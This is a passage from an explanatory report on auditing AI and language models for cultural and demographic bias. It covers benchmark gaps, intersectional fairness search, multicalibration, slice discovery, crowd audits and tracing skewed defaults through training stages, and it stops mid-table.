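A disaggregated evaluation can only measure performance for groups that appear in the test. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that some regions have no benchmark for many cultural topics. The best-known general benchmarks also have gaps.

Zahra and colleagues examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. They found that 117 of them ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced these to a single contributor. The set has 362 questions (8.4%) about the Global South, roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Without the 128 questions about Colombia, that falls to 234 (5.4%). A model that memorized Colombian founding dates could gain 2.7 percentage points, half as much as it could gain by correctly answering every question about the rest of the Global South.

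Counting countries would have made this benchmark look more varied than it is. For history, the Colombian questions also accept only the official date in a written record, and they don't cover who lived in a place before the Spanish founded a town there.

The same study looked at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations from a dataset released in 2023, 76.3% of the prompts were in English. The researchers compare this with an estimate that English accounts for 25.9% of internet users, a representation ratio of 2.9. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of prompts and an estimated 19.4% of users, a ratio of 0.09. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. If votes follow a similar pattern, a model could get much better at Hindi with little change in its overall ranking. The site's users may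 have changed since 2023, and other reference populations besides internet users would also be reasonable.

These counts are more reliable than the study's main scores. Zahra and colleagues scored every question on six scales of cultural narrowness, mostly using automated rules. Two people also scored 52 of the questions. Even after they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was low on three of the six scales and worse than chance on two. The abstract says every SimpleQA question requires checking in English-language archives, yet every question got the middle score on the rubric, defined as "Primarily English; alternatives exist".

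One remedy is to write the questions separately in each language. *MSQA* (2026) does this with 1,064 questions in the SimpleQA format, in 11 languages. It tests whether models that write a language fluently can also correctly answer questions about the culture around it.

### Locally written bias tests

Tests for stereotypes can have the same blind spot, because many began in English and reflect American concerns. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) compares three Japanese adaptations of English bias tests with a new test written by native Japanese speakers. Each of the new test's 152 dialogues ends with two possible replies, one of which relies on a stereotype. In one dialogue, a user asks how to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply is a greeting in English, which assumes that a white student speaks English, and the unbiased reply is in Japanese.

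The researchers tested nine models that work in Japanese. On the adapted tests, the models typically chose the unbiased reply 50% to 80% of the time, or more. On JUBAKU they averaged 23%, ranging from 13% to 33%, although random guessing would score 50%. People who had not helped write the test scored 91%.

The score is low partly because of how the researchers chose the dialogues. The writers tried each one on GPT-4o and kept it only if GPT-4o picked the biased reply. Otherwise, they could revise it up to three times before discarding it. Suppose a model gives biased replies to 100 of 1,000 dialogues. It would score 0% on a test made of those 100, even though it was unbiased 90% of the time. The 23% therefore doesn't estimate how often Japanese users get biased replies.

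The writers had tried to fool GPT-4o, so the failures of the nine other models show that different models share these weaknesses. It is less clear how much of the gap between JUBAKU and the adapted tests comes from JUBAKU's Japanese content, because the adapted tests were not selected to fool a model. Edits made to trick GPT-4o also lowered the other models' scores, so this selection explains at least part of the gap. To isolate the effect of local content, researchers would need to test the models on Japanese dialogues that nobody had screened against a model.

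The writers needed more revisions to get a biased reply from GPT-4o about race or religion than about ethnicity or regions of Japan. This may be because developers trained the model mainly against the stereotypes that get the most attention in the United States. A test adapted from an American one would focus on those same stereotypes.

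## Finding excluded groups that nobody listed

Every test that scores groups separately starts with a list of groups, and it can't detect a failure in a group that isn't on the list. A tax office might score its chatbot separately for employees, business owners and people abroad, and never learn that the chatbot fails recently widowed people, because nobody made them a category.

Groups go missing from the list for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different search.

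| Why the group is missing | Tax office example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchecked combination.** The auditor has the attributes but never combines them. | The office knows each person's age and region but has no score for older rural people. | Search the combinations with software. |
| **Unrecorded attribute.** No record holds the attribute, but it leaves traces. | Nobody notes who is widowed, but widowed people's questions mention a late husband or wife. | Look for clusters of similar failures. |
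| **Absent group.** The data contain no cases from the group. | People who cannot use the website never send a question. | Ask people outside the data. |

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

A group defined by two or more attributes at once, such as older rural women, is an *intersectional group*. In a toy example from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, people are either blue or green and either male or female, and a system accepts only blue men and green women. With 100 people in each combination, the acceptance rates are:

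| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Blue and green | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks colour and sex separately finds a 50% acceptance rate for each colour and each sex, although the system never accepts a blue woman or a green man.

The researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and they tested whether it also happens with real data. They trained programs on four datasets, about violent crime, law students, school pupils and incomes, and required equal false positive rates for each attribute separately. (In the crime data, a false positive might be a community wrongly labeled as violent.) On every dataset except the one about law students, these programs treated combinations of attributes much less evenly than programs trained to equalize the rates across combinations. The datasets had only 396 to 2,053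 records each, and the researchers measured the gaps on the training records, so the gaps could be different for new people.

Checking every combination by hand is impossible. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million complete combinations, and about 3.5 billion groups if a group can leave some attributes open. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, turned the search into a prediction problem:

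1. List each person's protected attributes, such as race and sex, and the system's decision. The auditor doesn't need to know what other information the system used.
2. Train a simple model to predict the decision from those attributes alone.
3. Compare the model with a constant guess. If it does better, its rule describes a group that the system treats differently. In the toy example, predicting "accepted" only for blue men is right 75% of the time, and a constant guess is right 50% of the time.
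4. Measure how unfairly the system treats that group.

The measure takes the group's size into account:

unfairness = group's share of the population × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

Men in the toy example score 0.5 × 0 = 0, and blue women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Some allowance for size is necessary because rates in tiny groups are unreliable, but multiplying by size gives a large group a higher score than a small one with the same gap. If a system accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores only 0.005. A group ten times as large would get the same score if its acceptance rate were five points below average. An auditor looking for excluded minorities should therefore report the gap and the group's size separately.

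Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do, no fast search will find the unfair group in every dataset. More data would not solve this, because the number of complete combinations doubles with each new attribute, while the number of people an auditor needs grows only roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

In their experiments, the researchers used a shortcut, linear regression, which gives each attribute a weight and adds the weights up. Using data on 1,994 American communities with 18 protected attributes, they found large gaps. But linear regression would detect nothing in the toy example, because neither colour nor sex alone predicts who gets in, so both weights would be zero. An auditor can fix this by entering each pair of attributes as a separate attribute, which takes more computing and data.

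The 2018 study compared the shortcut with an exhaustive search of 400 groups, defined by communities' percentages of white and Black residents. Training a program against the shortcut reduced the largest unfairness in those groups from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the shortcut had not missed anything large among them. Nobody could run the exhaustive search with 18 attributes, so Kearns and colleagues describe the unfairness the shortcut finds as a lower bound on the real unfairness.

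For language models, an auditor can add a second attribute to an existing test question. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built 479,066 such questions for *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), for example by changing "female employee" to "older female employee", while keeping the right answer the same. In one task, ten models had to judge whether a text was biased. Adding "white" to questions about gender lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. With "Black" added, the model corrected 44% of its earlier mistakes but got 34% of its earlier correct answers wrong.

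Any extra word might change a model's score, so the researchers also tested "standing" in a different task with five models. It changed the score by −0.008 on average, compared with +0.102 for "Black", though neither word had much effect on two of the models. The test items are artificial and the models are no longer current, but a good score on questions about women is still weak evidence of how a model handles questions about Black women or older women.

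### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan, instead of a decision. These forecasts are *calibrated* if about 30% of the people who get a forecast of 30% go on to repay, and the same holds for every other forecast.

A calibrated forecast can still hide a group within a community. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 800 have a 10% chance, so that on average 26% will repay. If a bank's program forecasts 26% for everyone, the forecast is calibrated, but it is too low for any of the 200 reliable borrowers to get a loan.

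*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard for such cases, called *multicalibration*. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within every reasonably large group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out. If "has a steady job and has never missed the rent" identifies the 200 people, the program must give them a forecast of about 90%. The rule doesn't have to mention race, sex or any other sensitive attribute, and nobody has to name the group in advance.

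The algorithm looks for a group and a range of forecasts where the average forecast is wrong, shifts those forecasts, and repeats until it finds no more large errors. The basic version checks every group, so doubling the number of groups doubles the time. Faster versions face the same computational barrier as the search for unfair combinations. The correction does not make the forecasts less accurate overall, which removes one common objection to fairness rules. But multicalibration can only fix errors a program makes in learning from its data. If the bank's records wrongly list a group's repaid loans as unpaid, the corrected forecasts will repeat the mistake.

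In practice, researchers often still use a fixed list of groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) evaluates between 10 and 18 listed groups per dataset and describes such lists as common in practical experiments. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to scores that estimate whether a model's answer is reliable. A user can trust those scores on medical questions, on average, if medicine is one of the included topics.

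*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models. Engineers list features, such as age and country, and the software finds groups defined by those features whose forecasts are off. It improved a standard measure of calibration error in 86% of the more than 120 models compared. That measure averages over all users, so it doesn't show whether small groups benefited. The software also doesn't correct parts of the data that contain too little information, which prevents false corrections but can leave a small group's errors in place.

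### Finding attributes that nobody recorded

If the data lack an attribute, an auditor can sometimes estimate it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes how to train a model to predict group membership, then correct the forecasts for the predicted groups. This provably lowers the upper bound on errors in the real groups. The method doesn't help with attributes nobody has thought of, such as widowhood at the tax office.

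A model can perform poorly on a group that its test data doesn't label, a problem that medical imaging researchers call *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of the label "lung cancer", which covers both solid and subsolid tumours. Suppose a program detects 95% of 900 solid tumours and 60% of 100 subsolid ones. A hospital that records only "lung cancer" would see a detection rate of 91.5% and have no reason to worry. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets. Experts can look for such subsets by adding the missing labels to the test data or by checking the errors for patterns, and software can help by clustering the images.

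The software approach is called *slice discovery*. A *slice* is a subset of test cases on which an auditor examines performance separately, whether or not it has a name. The search has four steps:

1. **Embed the cases.** Software turns each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases get similar numbers.
2. **Cluster them.** The software looks for similar cases with a high error rate. The correct answers have to stay in the data, because without them there is no error rate to calculate.
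3. **Describe each cluster.** The software or a person looks for a phrase that fits the cases in the cluster and few others.
4. **Confirm it on fresh data.** The auditor collects new cases that fit the description and checks whether the system fails on those too.

Suppose the tax chatbot gets 5% of 2,000 test questions wrong. The software finds a cluster of 40 questions with 18 wrong answers, best described as "tax return of a husband or wife who has died". The office then writes 100 new questions of this kind. If the chatbot gets 40 of them wrong, the weakness is real, but if it gets only 6 wrong, the high error rate in the original cluster was probably luck.

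Without the last step, the search will always seem to find an excluded group. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect system of being unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudged.

*Domino* (2022) is a well-known slice discovery method. It uses embeddings that represent pictures and phrases as comparable numbers, so it can describe a cluster of pictures with the phrases closest to it. It needs only a system's outputs, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product. Its embedding and clustering steps outperformed those of earlier methods. The paper lists weak slices as a problem for future work, and a group that gets somewhat worse service than average would often form one.

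*CASPER* (2026) reviews another method, which compares the average embedding of the cases a system got right with the average of those it got wrong. The method then retrieves sentences that match the difference, and a language model uses them to suggest what caused the errors. These suggestions are hypotheses and, like clusters, need to be tested on fresh data.

The choice of embedding limits what any of these methods can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation. If small differences in how a hospital took its X-rays cause the failures, the embeddings may have discarded those differences, leaving the failures scattered among the successes. The same could happen with text. An embedding that sorts questions by subject would place a tax question in African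 American Language beside the same question in mainstream English, so no cluster would form around the dialect. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the search with an embedding that captures style.

A slice is a kind of case, not a group of people. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical or anatomical slices as well as demographic ones. If a search turns up "blurred photographs of receipts", the auditor still has to find out who sends them. They might be people with old phones or shaky hands.

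### Slice discovery for language models

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), most slice discovery has dealt with image classification and a few narrow language tasks. *BehaviorBox* adapts the approach to find fine-grained differences between two language models. Open-ended answers are harder to search because someone must first decide which ones are wrong.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, added a person to the search. Their software picks out errors that might belong to the same group, or slice, and an annotator says whether they do. On several slices of a test about toxic comments, the best methods reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. But people had already defined those slices, so the experiment shows how well the method recovers known patterns and leaves open whether an annotator would recognize an unfamiliar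 one.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) looks for questions on which a model is overconfident. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each of 200 questions and gets 140 right, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. It might have got 90 out of 100 right on one subject and 50 out of 100 on another, with the two errors cancelling out. For each question, the method subtracts the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It then learns to place questions with similar gaps close together, and averages the gaps in each neighbourhood.

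They tested this on artificial data with three hidden clusters and a known true pattern. The software's estimates correlated with that pattern at 0.95, even without cluster labels. It did worse when a pattern was both weak and quick to change from one region to the next. On four real benchmarks and twelve language models, the researchers found hidden over- and underconfidence in many cases but not all. The method discourages very small neighbourhoods to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, so it could average away the problems of a group with only a few questions in the data.

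### Looking for people outside the data

Clustering cannot find people who never appear in the data. An auditor can start by comparing a system's users with the people it is supposed to serve. If 1% of taxpayers live abroad but only 0.2% of the users of a tax office's chatbot do, their representation ratio is 0.2. They may not need the chatbot, or its login page may reject foreign phone numbers. The office has to contact some of them to find out. To find groups with traits that its records don't cover, the office can ask helpline staff, libraries and advice centres who comes to them after failing to get help online.

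An audit's questions should leave room for unexpected answers. A form with boxes for age, sex and region can only record the categories its author thought of. An open question, such as "Is there anything about your situation that the chatbot didn't understand?", lets someone write "my husband died in March" or "I'm paid in two currencies". Open answers take longer to read, and some people will not want to give them. A useful compromise is to turn recurring answers into categories for the next round of tests.

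Auditors can also hand over part of the testing to other people. In a crowd audit, an organizer asks many people to try a system or judge its outputs. In a community-led audit, members of a community decide what to test and what counts as a failure. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found ordinary users can spot harms that formal audits overlook.

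### The crowd-audited atlas

Alexander and colleagues combined an automated search with paid crowd workers. To avoid testing only familiar settings such as hiring, they took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose between the options while playing 20 different characters from each group. If the groups' choices did not differ significantly, it could write a new scenario, up to three times.

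This produced 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character with other politics did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 48.6% of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

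The search kept going until it found gaps, so the count of 506 doesn't show how common they are. When the researchers retested 306 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the order of the groups in 93% of them and Qwen3.8-Max in 94%, so most of the gaps are probably not due to chance. But the other models played the same characters, and the character descriptions themselves may have contained stereotypes.

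Next, 500 American adults compared those 306 scenarios in pairs, making 8,010 choices about which one more urgently needed a review for bias. When two participants saw the same pair, they chose the same scenario 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But when all the choices were combined, 70 scenarios ranked clearly higher or lower in priority, compared with about 17 for random choices. Participants favoured scenarios with high stakes and those in which a group was unanimous. The size of the gap between groups mattered only for political ideology.

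The crowd overlooked some stereotypes and gave gender scenarios the lowest priority. The scenario about name tags ranked 276th out of 306. Several participants found its non-binary characters' wish for privacy believable, although portraying a whole group as private is a stereotype. In a scenario about a stranger at the door, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another wrote that "it definitely fits". People can overlook a stereotype because they share it, so the researchers recommend keeping dissenting comments alongside the ranking and deliberately including people from the communities portrayed.

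The design is also limited in finding unlisted groups because the researchers chose the three attributes, and the 14 groups within them, before participants began. A participant who suspected that AI agents misjudge deaf people, for example, could not add a scenario about them.

### Auditing how a model treats the person asking

Most audits of bias test what a model says about a group, or how it judges a member of one. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, argue that this leaves out the user. A model could describe a group fairly and still give its members worse advice. In the *situated interaction audits* they propose, the auditor sends the same request with different clues about who is asking:

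- a name, or another surface detail such as a neighbourhood
- a dialect or writing style
- a direct statement, such as "I go to church" or "I was diagnosed with depression"

Audits can include groups they usually miss by using people's direct statements about themselves, because religion, illness and sexual orientation rarely appear in the data unless people volunteer them.

The researchers tried the method with Chilean names, which can signal social class as well as gender. They sent three models requests for advice in nine areas of life, using 118 combinations of first name and surname. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's replies to people with high-status names were 0.48 standard deviations more positive in tone. An AI judge also rated those replies more helpful, by 0.26 standard deviations. Qwen-2.5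 took a more positive tone with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

These results are tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for all of them together, and human ratings of helpfulness correlated only moderately with the AI judge's (0.42). Because the pattern reversed between models, an auditor can't assume which group will get the worse advice.

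Such audits need local people, for example to choose the names. An auditor from another country would probably not know which Chilean surnames sound wealthy, and translating an English list of names would not help. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in choosing the clues and interpreting the results.

### Who takes part and who is paid

People who volunteer for an audit tend to already use the system, have time to spare and expect someone to act on what they report. Paying participants brings in people who cannot afford to work for free, but it does not reach everyone. Participants in the atlas study received $3, or about $19 an hour, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All were proficient in English, 55% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 45% were liberal or very liberal, compared with 23% who were conservative or very conservative.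 People who are missing from a system's data because they are rarely online will also be missing from online participant pools, including the online raters used in post-training.

The method of payment also matters. Some companies offer *bias bounties*, which reward people for reporting flaws. Bounties suit people who can document a failure convincingly, and those people may not belong to the group it harms. Bounties also pay nothing to a member of the group who spends an afternoon testing and finds that the system works, though that result is useful. Paying testers for their time avoids both problems. To reach people who aren't online, an auditor may have to pay a local organization to find them and run sessions in person, in their own language.

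### When a search finds nothing

A crowd audit can easily miss a group even if its participants are a random sample. Suppose 500 people test a chatbot that serves 1% of the population badly, and each tester from that group has a 20% chance of running into the fault, recognizing it and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.998 to the power of 500, or 37%. For a group that is 0.1% of the population, the chance is 90%. Real crowds are not random samples, so audits are even more likely to miss people who are hard to reach.

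A software search can miss a group because the data doesn't record the attribute that defines it, the embedding doesn't capture that attribute, or the group is too small for the method to separate from noise. Auditors can measure part of this risk by planting a failure. The tax office could alter a test copy of its chatbot so that it gives wrong answers about income from lodgers, then ask a team that doesn't know about the change to run the usual search. If the team misses the planted failure, it could also have missed a real one of the same size.

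After several such trials, the office could replace "we found no excluded groups" with a claim readers can check, such as "our search usually finds a topic that makes up 2% of questions if the chatbot gets at least a third of those wrong". That claim covers only people who send questions. For everyone else, the office can report whom it contacted, how many replied and which groups it could not reach.

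## Finding the stage that produced a skewed default

A developer who finds that a chatbot gives Australians the American tax date still has to work out what to change. Training on more Australian text won't help if the model can already produce the right date, and new raters won't fix an American assumption that comes from a hidden instruction added after training. The pattern of failures gives a first clue about which stage is responsible.

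| What the auditor finds | Likely source | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong even when the prompt names Australia | Too little training text about Australian tax | Add such text, or let the system look the date up |
| The answer is right when the prompt names Australia, but the base model already favours the American date when it doesn't | The mix of pretraining text | Change the mix, or label pages by place |
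| The base model spreads its guesses, but the assistant nearly always gives the American date | Post-training | Change the example answers or the raters |
| The model is right on its own but wrong inside the product | A system prompt or another added step | Edit that step |

### Measuring every stage, then changing one

The auditor first picks a single contrast, such as American against Australian dates, and measures it at every stage. They count how often each date appears in the training text and the example answers, then measure how probable the base model makes it and how often the finished assistant gives it. A jump between two stages suggests a cause but doesn't establish it, because several things change at once. For example, when a base model becomes an assistant, it also learns to answer questions.

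To find the cause, someone has to change one stage and hold the others fixed. Suppose two companies each have a base model and a set of example answers. An auditor trains both models on both sets and counts the replies that give only the American date. (The figures are invented.)

| | Company A's example answers | Company B's example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's base model | 60% | 55% |
| Company B's base model | 25% | 20% |

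Swapping the base model changes the result by 35 points, and swapping the example answers changes it by 5, so most of the difference between the companies comes from pretraining. The auditor should repeat each training run with several random seeds, in case the 5-point change is noise.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study 32 errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same base made more similar errors than models trained on the same example answers. The group whose viewpoint a model takes as its default may not follow this pattern, so the design is more useful to an auditor than the result.

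### How American English becomes the default

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared the use of American and British English from the training text to the finished reply. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, such as "catalog" and "catalogue". For longer passages, they wrote DiAlign, a program that compares how often each phrase appears in American and British books. It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages as American or British.

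| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text (six corpora) | American share of spelling pairs | 73–87% |
| Pretraining text (six corpora) | American share of vocabulary pairs | 61–75% |
| Post-training data (21 datasets) | American share of 28.9 million matched words | 76% overall, 65–90% by dataset |
| Tokenizers (nine) | Extra pieces needed for British vocabulary | 13–19% |
| Prediction (ten models) | Which of two matched sentences costs more to predict | The British one, in all ten |
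| Replies to a request for English (ten models) | Share that DiAlign classed as American | 66–79% |
| Replies to a request for British English (ten models) | Share that DiAlign classed as American | 30–70% |

A tokenizer splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model processes. Developers often reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer splits every test word exactly as GPT-4's does. A model can therefore inherit an American skew from a borrowed component.

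Prediction cost measures how unexpected a model finds a text:

cost = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over the text's *n* tokens

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences that differed only in the regional form, and for the main test they kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. A tokenizer that splits British forms into more tokens therefore can't explain why the model gave the British versions lower probability.

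Every stage leans toward American English, but most of this evidence is correlational. Nobody retrained a model on more British text to see whether its replies changed. The gap between the two varieties was wider after post-training in all five model families that the researchers could compare. They say that only a controlled experiment could establish post-training as the cause. The researchers changed only the instruction. Asking for British English cut GPT-4o's American share from 79% to 45% on encyclopedic questions. StableLM-2's fell only from 74% to 70%, perhaps because such a small model follows instructions poorly.

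DiAlign also classed 72–80% of the pretraining text as American, close to the share for ordinary replies. This fits the idea that models reproduce the mix they learned from without exaggerating it much, although these models may not have been trained on those corpora.

The researchers tested the corpora against parity, meaning equal use of both varieties, but that is only one possible baseline. The United States has about five times Britain's population, so a corpus that matched those two populations would be about 83% American. By that standard, most of these corpora contain too little American English. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia also use largely British conventions, and counting their English speakers would lower the expected American share considerably.

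### Experiments on pretraining and post-training

Work on open models has traced other skews to different stages. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that more than 780 saved versions of various models assigned to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In a small OLMo model, the preference for stereotypes arose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards.

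Opinions seem to settle later, when a model is trained on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on two sets of example answers, then asked them 550 questions about contested topics. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a machine-written set, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the share that supported immigration by 15. Since the base model was the same, the example answers caused the difference.

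The next step in post-training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually had less effect, although one training method still raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain that both answers in a standard pair often take the same stance, so the model gets little signal about which stance to adopt. When they built pairs with clearly opposed stances, this step could change a model's values too.

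These results are compatible if pretraining supplies the associations and post-training selects among them. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the short answers of 105 models. When asked to pick a word, an OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after training on example answers, it chose "serendipity" more than any other word, in 27 of 198 tries. Across the census's prompts, the base model already ranked the models' shared answers high, and training on example answers concentrated its choices on them. Country defaults also strengthened during post-training in CROQ and in the comparison by Mor-Lan and colleagues. In OpinionQA, the income groups a model matched best changed after human-feedback training.

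An auditor who finds that a skew jumps at some stage should read a sample of that stage's data before blaming the training method, because the same stage can use very different data in different models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed two OLMo models through the same sequence of stages. A bias toward harmless options appeared in the chat model when it learned from preference pairs, but not in the reasoning model. The chat model's pairs ranked an assistant's conduct, while the reasoning model's ranked the quality of its reasoning.

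### Hidden prompt rewriting in image systems

Some skews enter after training. Many commercial image generators use a language model to expand the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Users usually can't switch this off, and the websites don't show the new prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, all of which let programmers see the rewritten prompts.

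The researchers wrote 280 English prompts about everyday scenes, such as a living room. They also named a place in each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, for 31 pairings of language and place. That makes 280 × 32, or 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages. For each scene they compared the rewritten prompt that named a place with the rewritten prompt that didn't:

markedness = 1 − similarity of the two prompts' embeddings

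The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by Britain. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Naming a place should change a prompt somewhat, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. The low American score suggests that the rewriter treats a scene with no stated location much like an American one. Comparisons among English-speaking places are the fairest, because for other places the prompt language changed too.

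The added words are more troubling. For Switzerland and for Finland's Swedish speakers, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The rewriters put snow and birches into Finnish scenes about advertising and politics, and repeatedly used pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico.

An image model might have drawn those things even without the rewriting. To isolate the rewriter's effect, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Each model's biases apply equally to both versions, so any consistent difference between the images comes from the rewriting. Another AI model then described the images, and the researchers compared the words in its descriptions.

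Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian images, and cobblestones and pubs of the British ones, only when the prompts were rewritten. India was a partial exception. The image models already drew bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This is good causal evidence, but the main test covered only one rewriter and four English-speaking countries. A smaller test on Switzerland had a result in the same direction. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the stereotyping in the commercial products comes from rewriting, because their image models may differ from the open ones. In those products, about 33–46% of the distinctive words in the image descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

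An audit has to cover both the product as people use it and the model inside it. Testing the image model alone would miss the rewriter's contribution, while an auditor who saw only the finished product could wrongly blame the image model. The same applies to a chatbot with a system prompt. Outside auditors depend on companies for this access, and companies can withdraw it. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image system, but the company stopped providing the rewritten prompts.

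### Knowledge that a model has but does not express

A model can answer a question about a culture wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CultureScope, records a model's internal activity as it answers a question, such as where Greeks go on holiday. It then inserts that activity into a second prompt that asks for a list of related cultural items. The list gives a rough picture of what the model drew on when it answered.

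The lists for neighbouring cultures overlapped. For example, items distinctive of China appeared under South Korea, and items distinctive of Iran appeared under Azerbaijan. For Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, the models produced few distinctive items. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models probably contain too little information about these places. If so, trying to elicit more of it would not help much.

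Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, reached a different conclusion about mythology. They tested 18 open models on 27 roles, such as sky god, in ten traditions:

| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier reads the tradition from the model's internal activity when the model sees a god's name and role | 79% |
| The model picks the right name from a list of up to ten | 67% |
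| The model writes the name itself | 26% |

In all 18 models, the most common outcome was that the classifier identified the tradition but the model failed to write its name. The researchers call this suppression, meaning that the model encodes the culture but loses it in the final steps that turn internal activity into words. When they swapped internal activity between prompts about different traditions, the model's preferred name changed mostly for swaps in the last quarter of the network, which supports the idea that the loss happens late.

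"Suppression" may be too strong a word. The classifier only had to identify the tradition from a name, whereas the model had to produce the name itself. Plenty of people would recognize Ukko as Finnish but couldn't name the Finnish sky god. A classifier could also identify the tradition 60% of the time from spelling alone. And if a famous god were crowding out the right one, the model should keep giving the same wrong name, but when it failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The multiple-choice test provides better evidence of crowding out, since 49% of the errors about Roman figures went to the Greek counterpart.

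The two studies can both be right, since well-documented myths are a different subject from daily life in Ethiopia. An auditor can tell the cases apart by asking a question that names the place, then asking it again with a list of options that includes the answer. A model that fails both times probably needs more training text about the place. If it succeeds only with the list, it has some of the knowledge, and a fix at a later stage may be enough.

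### What each repair achieves

The effects of adding or removing a source of training text are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to balance on two tests, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other. Every source they removed raised the stereotype score for physical appearance, but that result is weak because the same score varied by 19 points among ten models that differed only in their random seed.

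In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) varied the labels instead. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, but only one model in each pair also saw each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked both models questions such as which agency publishes census figures, once for each of two countries, and checked whether the model shifted toward the right answer each time. The prompt named the country for both models.

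| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

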